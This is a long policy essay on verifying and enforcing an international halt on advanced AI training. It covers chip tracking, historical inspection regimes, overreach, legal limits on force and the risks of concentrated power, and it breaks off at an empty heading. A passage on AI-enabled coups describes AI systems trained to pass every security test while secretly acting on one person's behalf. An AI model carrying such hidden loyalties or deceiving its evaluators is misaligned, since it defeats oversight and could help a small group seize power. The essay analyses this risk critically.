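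The tracking rules were close to becoming law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill, which included chip-tracking requirements, on 8 December. The House had not yet voted on it.

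The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that signal-based location checks protect privacy, do not enable government surveillance and would let American companies export more chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on these chips. This argument applies to code inside the chip, and much less to an audit that counts chips in a room.

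The objection that tracking cannot work has weakened. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Faisal adds that at the end of November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

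Remote shut-off is a separate matter, and Nvidia publicly rejected it in 2025. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and asked Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "back doors", hidden means of access or control. Nvidia said it did not. Within days its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them too. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject them, since few Chinese customers would buy a chip that the US government could turn off.

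The passage Rehman quotes from the act calls for a way to detect diversion and does not mention shutting chips down. A location check shows an official where a chip is, but a shut-off would let that official stop a bank, a hospital or an army from using it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspected side would be giving its rival a weapon as well as information, and would tolerate much less.

Still, China has some reason to treat reporting and remote control together, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip able to report to a foreign government will never be controlled by it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China opposes the act and two related bills. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A treaty,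 for example, might allow a chip to be switched off only by an order that both Washington and Beijing had signed. The American export rules are unilateral and offer China no such protection.

### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to build official access into hardware. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. The plan closely resembled current ideas for AI chips, including strong secrecy, an exception for approved purposes and two custodians so that neither could act alone.

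In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. Each call began with a block of data that the police would need to identify the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the block was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed and then use strong encryption that the police could not open. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip, and the project ended within a few years.

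Nvidia cited the Clipper chip in 2025 as a warning that back doors make everyone less secure. The flaw Blaze discovered in it supports a somewhat different warning, because it let users evade police eavesdropping but did not let strangers listen in. Evasion is the more pressing worry for location checks, because a smuggler who owns an AI chip has the strongest reason to defeat the check and can work on it for years.

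Other encryption policies of the 1990s provide better evidence for Nvidia's point. US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad, often with keys of only 40 bits. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption anyway, and the government dropped most of the limits by 2000. But the weak versions remained in old code, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them.

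The comparison has limits, because anyone can copy encryption software but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. A location check also does not have to weaken encryption or let officials read anything. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument against remote shut-off, and against giving officials a key to the computations, than against checking a chip's location.

### Who sets the limit and who acts on the result

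Even a perfect measurement of a training run would not show that the limit was in the right place. Baker and colleagues note that, under their own proposals, inspectors could prove that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit, but governments would still need separate evidence that models below the limit were safe.

Someone must also judge unclear results. In the example above, 200,000 chip-hours might be evidence of poor engineering or of a secret project. Daley writes that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what a check reveals but cannot determine how much risk a government should accept or who should rule on ambiguous evidence. He proposes that experts from both sides test the methods before negotiations begin, so that politicians have fewer chances to invent technical objections later.

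Verification also has to be fast, because a developer can copy a finished model in hours. Daley says that discovering a violation afterwards gives inspectors information but no warning. He wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Even then, a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the race has little reason to join an agreement, however well inspectors protect its secrets.

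The same equipment would also verify compliance with a limit that many of the people subject to it had never accepted. If the United States and China set a ceiling for everyone, a company in India could prove that it had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a medical model without revealing any of its code or patient records. Officials in Washington and Beijing could then use that proof to shut the project down.

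## International overreach

If the United States and China shut down an Indian company's medical AI project for exceeding a limit in their agreement, they could say they were only enforcing that agreement. India could call this overreach because it had never accepted the limit. Even if India had joined the agreement, it could object that stopping a medical model went beyond the agreement's purpose of preventing superintelligence.

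Overreach takes five main forms, and an agreement can guard well against one and badly against another.

| Form | What happens | What it could look like with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the mandate | A body uses its powers for a purpose its members never gave it | Technical staff forbid a harmless method because it threatens a powerful member's industry |
| Espionage | A state uses inspections to learn about something else | An inspector checking for forbidden training studies how an army uses its chips |
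| Reaching into domestic law | A national law that carries out the agreement punishes conduct far from its purpose | Prosecutors charge a student over a coding exercise |
| Unequal rules | Some states escape rules that bind others, or judge their own cases | A leading power blocks inspections of its own data centres |
| Force | A state attacks or sabotages another without legal grounds, or does more than the danger requires | A government bombs a data centre on weak evidence |

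### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM depended on experts lent and paid by member states. From 1993 it set up cameras at weapons plants and research sites, eventually covering more than 300. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the images to Baghdad by radio relay.

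Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that the Americans who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages were valuable to US military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its soldiers.

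In January 1999 the US government confirmed only part of the spying, a separate operation that used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraq used to direct its efforts to hide weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, and it served their mandate. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that, according to officials, any other intelligence the United States received was a by-product of the inspectors' work.

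The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials and from documents describing the operation. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe it, because the relay stations stood in the open and Iraqi agents were always taking them apart. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office said it had only rumours when the first reports of spying appeared in January. The office added that the charges, if true, would damage disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere.

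Gellman's sources said that American officials had considered this damage beforehand. They went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely and did not want their access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. If the account is right, UNSCOM kept to its mandate while one of its members abused it. Iraq was hiding weapons work from the inspectors, but it was also right that a hostile government was using them to spy on it.

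The UN responded by changing who employed the inspectors. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible and monitoring only to fulfil Security Council resolutions, as Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It still wanted monitoring to be, "if anything, more intrusive". That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Under the UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284*, UNMOVIC's staff would be international civil servants, who are forbidden by the UN Charter from taking instructions from any government.

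This reform was sensible but came too late to save the inspections. Iraq had stopped them after American and British bombing in December 1998, and inspectors did not return until November 2002. Ekeus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that the Security Council had dissolved what was arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament (Iraq Inquiry, *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

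The MIRI draft agreement would go back to the kind of arrangement that the UN gave up. It relies heavily on inspectors and intelligence services from the United States and China, and its technical body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that the two powers will insist on checking for themselves. They are probably right, since the American officials in Gellman's account felt the same way about UNSCOM. But every other member would then admit inspectors from two rival powers, protected mainly by their promise to report only what is relevant. For surprise inspections, the draft adds a better safeguard by letting the host country approve the team's members.

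### From a treaty to a doorknob

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply its bans to their own citizens. The US Congress did so in 1998 with a law that covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In 2006 and 2007 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, used two irritant chemicals against a former friend who was expecting a child by Bond's husband. Bond spread them at least 24 times on surfaces such as the woman's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The victim usually noticed the powder, and her only injury was a burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with water.

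Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. Nobody disputed what she had done. The overreach came from American officials, who applied a law against chemical warfare to a local assault without any request from an international body.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct, but that applying it to her was unconstitutional. The ruling came seven years after her arrest and did not settle how far Congress may go to carry out a treaty.

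Scher and colleagues cite the same 1998 law as a precedent for making American companies comply with an AI agreement. The wording of such a law would matter even more than it did for chemicals, because so much ordinary software performs tasks that could count as AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

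A broad definition can widen a government's authority without any treaty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

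Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that this would ban AI already in use. The first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say that today's models can do both. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

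Sanders and Casar could answer that the ban covers the leading companies' present work because they mean to stop it. That is a fair answer about the companies, but it is a less convincing defence of the word "possess", which could make someone an offender for keeping a capable open-weight model they had downloaded and never used for research. The MIRI draft is stricter about training but would let that person keep the model.

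The bill also leaves officials to decide what "greatly" means. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Schlangen notes that people could dispute whether a doubling is enough. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is arbitrary and will become outdated, but a developer can at least work out whether a project exceeds it. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, so a narrower bill would need to add a definition.

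### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to account for its nuclear material. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, three voted against and eleven abstained. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did the same nine days after that.

Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of writing a biased report that gave Israel a pretext to attack. They also alleged that the agency had passed secrets to Israel, including information about Iranian scientists, and complained that it would not condemn attacks on sites it inspects. The dates of the vote and the attack are documented, but the alleged leaks are unproved. Grossi denied that a report had caused the war. He also said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which is hard to reconcile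 with the claim that he was making Israel's case.

Iran's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not let inspectors see all its nuclear sites, yet it attacked Iran, a member that did admit inspectors, though grudgingly. The IAEA had no power to authorise or prevent the attack. A state under inspection may therefore have reason to fear an accurate report if other governments will treat it as grounds for war.

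Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, and they lost track of its highly enriched uranium. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but UN sanctions returned later that month and Iran declared the agreement void in November. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty more severely if the governments that receive the inspectors' findings are also entitled to attack.

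### Two members decide

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council made up of the United States and China appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy, adopts the budget and can amend the treaty. Its members also fund the regular budget. Every positive decision needs the consent of both countries.

Other governments can propose amendments, which the Council does not have to adopt. They can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to join its discussions. But once the United States and China agree on an amendment, it takes effect for everyone.

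The limit on training also applies to the two leaders. In that respect the draft is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. The draft is unequal in who judges whether a country has complied.

Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country could face up to 20 such inspections a year, nearly three times the seven the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

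Both Council members must approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft's general rule of consensus would also seem to prevent the Council from finding the United States or China in violation unless the accused country agreed.

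Each of the two would still have intelligence services watching the other, and enough power to respond if it found cheating. A small member that suspected one of them of cheating would have neither.

### Enforcement against outsiders

The draft is meant to keep countries that don't join from obtaining AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a state or company still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

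Any member could take such action on "credible evidence", without the Council's prior approval, and could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a state that followed these rules. The Council would review the action afterwards and could penalise an abuse, though again only by consensus.

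Scher and colleagues would rather write these rules down than leave the threat of force unspoken, as it is in many treaties, because they think clear threats deter better and written limits may help to prevent misuse. Their argument is reasonable, but one of the draft's definitions weakens the limits. Under it, any AI development that breaks the training rules without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. The Indian company's medical model, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall under that assumption whatever its developers intended. A strike would still have to be proportionate, but the government carrying it out would be the first to judge whether it was.

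A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. These terms would make it much harder for a country to do the same, but they would also constrain one that left because the Council had abused its powers.

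### Would force be lawful?

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen set out three exceptions: consent of the country concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

The MIRI draft appeals to self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require action before an attack. Corn and Jensen consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about strategic competition, and a project that might kill everyone would make a better case for self-defence. Some lawyers also interpret "imminent" loosely, so that a state may act at its last real chance to stop an attack. On that reading,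 a government might be entitled to strike a laboratory about to start runaway AI self-improvement, but bombing a half-built data centre would be much harder to justify.

The law of self-defence is also hard to apply because the draft mainly addresses loss of control, in which nobody intends an attack. A company that builds a dangerous system by mistake has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense, and the law was not written for such accidents.

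States that sign the agreement arguably consent to force, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The UN Charter also prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. The safest legal route would be a UN Security Council resolution. The United States and China could each veto one, and even with their support it would need seven other votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. That is achievable, but it might take longer than a fast-moving project allows.

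Cyber sabotage is easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force. It could still break the separate rule against coercive intervention if the aim was to dictate another state's choices on matters that are its own to decide. A campaign to make a country abandon an AI project seems to fit that description. What counts as force is unclear even in famous cases. Many argue that Stuxnet, the software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen found no state that had said so.

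Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, even without a treaty, a state could use the threat of sabotage or attack as leverage to demand inspections of a rival's AI projects. They say these inspections could help keep any conflict limited. But the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so threatening military strikes would meet the same legal objection. Inspections obtained this way might also have no agreed limits, which would make it hard for the inspected state to prove that its rival had gone too far.

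Governments sometimes act without waiting for legal agreement. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that another American operation against Iran had no Security Council authorisation and was not a response to an armed attack. A country deciding whether to trust the written limits on Protective Actions would also consider cases like this.

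### Rules without a vote

A government outside the Council can object that it would be accepting permanent limits on an important industry from two foreign powers, which could later tighten those limits without its consent. Both powers have companies that compete with its own. Even if the two powers acted honestly, they might give little weight to a poorer country's need for better medical or agricultural models.

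Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement has to reflect the current distribution of power, because no halt can succeed without the United States and China, and both would have a large say under any rules. The agreement can also respond faster to new technology if fewer countries must approve each change. The Council could admit other powerful states later, and members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

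The Security Council's handling of Iraq gives this argument some support. The Council ordered a review of its Iraq policy in January 1999 and did not agree on a new inspection body until December. An AI developer could do a great deal in that time. But a small council can also be indecisive. If it has two members and needs unanimity, it can do nothing when they disagree, as the United States and China often do. The IAEA's board has 35 members, but it was able to find Iran in breach because it votes by majority.

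Supporters of a ban also argue that few countries would need forcing. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that any country that understood the danger would want to sign and help with enforcement. This may be true of a government that has not yet thought about superintelligence, but it does not address one that accepts the danger and still thinks the training limit is too low, or one that fears the Council more than superintelligence.

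Governments accept far more inspection than they once did. In the United Nations' *Lecture at the fourth training course for future staff of UNMOVIC*, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said that ideas about what is incompatible with sovereignty were slowly changing and that visits by foreign inspectors had become common in arms control. He attributed this mainly to the need for assurance about states that had committed to forgo nuclear weapons. His explanation fits countries that join an AI agreement much better than those that refuse.

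### Where governments stand

The United States, whose consent the MIRI draft requires, opposes international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that international rules made in the name of safety protect established companies, hold back developing countries and increase the danger of "tyrannical control". According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, President Trump rejected any international scheme at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

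A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord of voluntary commitments with AI companies at the White House. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord shows that the administration accepts some oversight of AI as long as the oversight is American.

However, American policy does reach beyond the country's borders. Kratsios said Trump had repealed an earlier export framework that put partners such as India in a "second tier", and countries outside the Council could make much the same complaint about the MIRI draft. But the export rule of November 2026 still lets the Commerce Department decide which foreign data centres may receive advanced chips, partly on the basis of their customers, and the countries affected have no vote on that either.

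Other governments want more cooperation. In the week of Trump's speech, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Aguirre, who describes these events, welcomed the calls but wanted enforceable measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to recursive self-improvement. A government that agrees people should control AI may still refuse to let foreign officials inspect its data centres.

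China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These proposals stress equal participation and help for developing countries. They are hard to reconcile with a council of two, and they do not commit China to accept American inspectors or a limit on training.

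The European Union can already enforce its AI rules against foreign developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the EU expects that policy to cover training done outside Europe.

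An American developer could call it overreach for the EU to regulate what it does in California. But the EU's power depends on access to its market, and a company that finds the terms unacceptable can stop selling there, though it would lose a market of about 450 million people. A developer could not avoid the MIRI draft's limits by leaving a market, because they would apply in every country.

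## Centralised control over AI

Control over AI is centralised when a few actors decide who may build or use the most advanced systems. Developers cannot escape rules that apply in every country, so it matters a great deal who writes those rules and who holds the strongest AI while everyone else obeys them.

Centralised control over AI could take at least three forms, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A government could license a few companies and forbid everyone else to train large models. Several governments could set up one joint project and close down its competitors. Or governments could halt the training of stronger models everywhere, including in their own countries, as the MIRI draft agreement would.

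| Arrangement | Who keeps the strongest AI | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| A few licensed developers | Each company keeps its own | The government that grants the licences, along with its courts and legislature |
| One joint international project | The project | The member governments, if they agree and the project still obeys them |
| A halt that binds everyone | Whoever had the best models when the halt began, though nobody may train stronger ones | The treaty's governing body, which under the MIRI draft means the United States and China acting together |

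Licensed companies still have rivals. If one abuses its position, customers can go elsewhere and the government can withdraw its licence. The harm from licensing falls on newcomers who never get a licence.

A joint project would have no rivals. Its closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. According to Bostrom, most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb favoured such proposals, but by then they had little influence. The members of a joint AI project could limit its power by confining it to the first stage of training and leaving private companies to adapt and sell the models. It is unclear whether these limits would hold if the project had much stronger AI than its supervisors.

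A halt would prevent anyone from building stronger AI, but it would not remove existing advantages. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so a company with a powerful unreleased model could stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and by more invasive means.

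A halt could also lead to a joint project to develop AI. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments would then have to decide who controls that project.

### How a small group could seize power

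Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Combined with the usual worry about nonproliferation, their argument runs as follows:

1. Those who enforce restrictions on AI exempt themselves.
2. The exempt gain abilities that others lack.
3. Until now, rulers have needed many people's cooperation, which has limited what they could do.
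4. Advanced AI can replace that cooperation.
5. A seizure of power therefore becomes easier, and harder to reverse.

Enforcers often have practical reasons to keep what they forbid to others. Bostrom suggests that a global body overseeing nuclear disarmament could keep some nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to rearm. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, which was one reason the Soviet Union rejected it. An agency searching for secret AI projects would probably want the best AI for the job. But governments can choose to bind themselves. The MIRI draft applies its training limit to the United States and China, although each could veto a finding that it had cheated. A joint project and a licensing system both include an exemption by design, but a halt that its leaders also obey does not.

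The value of an exemption depends on how far ahead it puts its holder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about exclusive access to superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Today, a company with a six-month lead may have little more than a better product. If AI research became ten times faster, as in the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which progress is so fast that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) decides what happens to the world. Nobody could force the project to share its power, though it might choose to, for example by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders.

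One historical reason for doubt is that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to rule the world. However, it had few bombs at first, and trying to occupy other countries would have required the support of millions of soldiers, taxpayers and voters.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how much such support can matter. Bostrom notes that the plotters at one point had all three Soviet nuclear briefcases, which are used to authorise a launch. But officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. This check on power is unreliable, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao all found enough people to carry out mass killings.

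Soldiers, police and officials can refuse a leader's orders, but AI could remove that check if a government replaced them with systems that obeyed one person. In the 1991 Moscow coup, robots loyal to the plotters would have stormed the parliament building, which soldiers refused to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also fear secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a system trained to pass every security test and then act on that person's behalf once the army had deployed it. These warnings concern future systems, which would have to be able to do most of the work of an army or a civil service and remain under the plotters' control.

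A president could carry out a coup of this kind without a treaty or a monopoly, by buying obedient AI in a competitive market. Centralisation makes the danger worse, because nobody else can match a monopolist's abilities and an army with only one supplier depends entirely on that supplier's honesty. With five developers instead of one, five groups could attempt a coup, but each would face four others with similar technology.

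### Could a tyranny last for ever?

The best-known totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler lost a war, the Soviet government killed far fewer people at home after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks the main weakness of such regimes is succession, because a regime survives only if its next leaders still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian regime must let potential leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the regime. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

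A dictator could train AI systems to enforce the same policies indefinitely, because the systems would not grow old or lose faith after visiting a richer country. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries left for comparison. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured such a government, Bostrom writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative and discover that it worked better.

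It is hard to say how likely this is. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more, or about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk were constant. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and it was not a forecast about AI, which he listed in the same post among the threats that did not worry him. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives a higher but conditional guess of "far less than 50%" for global totalitarianism within a century or two, even if a world government already exists.

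80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains why stable totalitarianism may be unlikely. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this, but they all had to rely on human soldiers and informers, so their failures are weaker evidence about a regime that could rely on AI.

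Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against a threat might prove more dangerous than the threat. His warning applies to AI nonproliferation, although the MIRI draft would not create a world government. The two members of its council would remain powerful rivals, and Caplan's argument implies that such rivalry makes tyranny harder to sustain. A more realistic danger is that the two governments would stop competing over AI and use the agreement to keep everyone else behind. A joint project would go further, because it would end the rivalry in AI development altogether.

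### Is a race worse?

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse their agreement, but they think the current course is far more dangerous in this respect. They expect a private company, perhaps with help from government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, they might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. Perhaps one to ten people would be in charge, and little could stop them making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to set up better institutions.

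They also point out that many of the powers in the draft already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a democracy can survive such powers, but not that it can safely keep adding to them.

The comparison is most convincing if superintelligence is near. If it were fifty years away, the danger from the one to ten people would be distant, but inspectors would start work immediately. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so it is better to stop too early than too late. Recent progress has strengthened their position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass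 people in virtually every field, but that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers.

The argument also assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. If its makers lost control of it, they could not use it to rule anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 50 per cent chance of producing superintelligence in the years that a halt would cover, and that its makers have a 20 per cent chance of controlling it and would use it to seize power in 30 per cent of those cases. The race then carries a 3 per cent risk of tyranny (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) and a 40 per cent risk of loss of control (0.5 × 0.8). If the halt had a 5 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, it would threaten political freedom more than the race would, and its supporters would have to justify it by the risk of loss of control. The harder someone thinks it is to control AI, the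 less the warning about one to ten people adds to the case for a halt.

Even if superintelligence is near and controllable, power would end up with so few people only if one competitor won the race outright. If a dozen companies in several countries stayed within months of one another, each would face rivals with similar AI. The alternative to a halt would then be wide diffusion of AI, which makes misuse more likely but a takeover by one group less likely.

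Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, though with great uncertainty, that centralising development in a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, but it acknowledges that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. The arguments against centralising count more against a joint project than against a halt, under which nobody would be building AGI.

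Rivalry protects people only while no competitor gets far ahead. Scher and colleagues expect AI that does AI research to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, which could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Their reply to the charge of authoritarianism is strong if they are right, but much weaker if progress is gradual and many developers keep up.

### Open weights as a check on power

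Publishing model weights seems an obvious remedy if the danger is exclusive access. A newspaper could use a downloaded model to analyse leaked documents without telling anyone, and a small country could run public services on one without letting the US or Chinese government change its answers or cut off access. Independent researchers could also check these models for secret loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one.

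But the weights are of little use without chips to run them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fits on a single H100, so someone with 16 of these chips can run 16 copies, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 100,000. This difference matters a great deal in a contest to do AI research, find flaws in the software of every bank or fill a country's social media with propaganda, though it hardly matters to a reporter with a question about a document.

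The company would also decide which of its own models to publish. It could release an older one and keep the best for itself, while learning from everything its rivals release. Even a six-month gap between public models and its best one would matter much more if AI sped up research.

Open weights protect users well against a supplier that censors them or cuts them off, but do little against an AI leader with better models and far more chips. They also make the same abilities available to terrorists. Governments that wanted many groups to be able to keep the leader in check would have to spread computing power as well as models.

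A halt would change the balance somewhat. Public models would stop falling further behind, and the leaders' remaining advantage would come from chips and whatever they had not released. But under the MIRI draft, officials could switch off the chips of anyone who ran public models on a large scale.

### Concentration without a treaty

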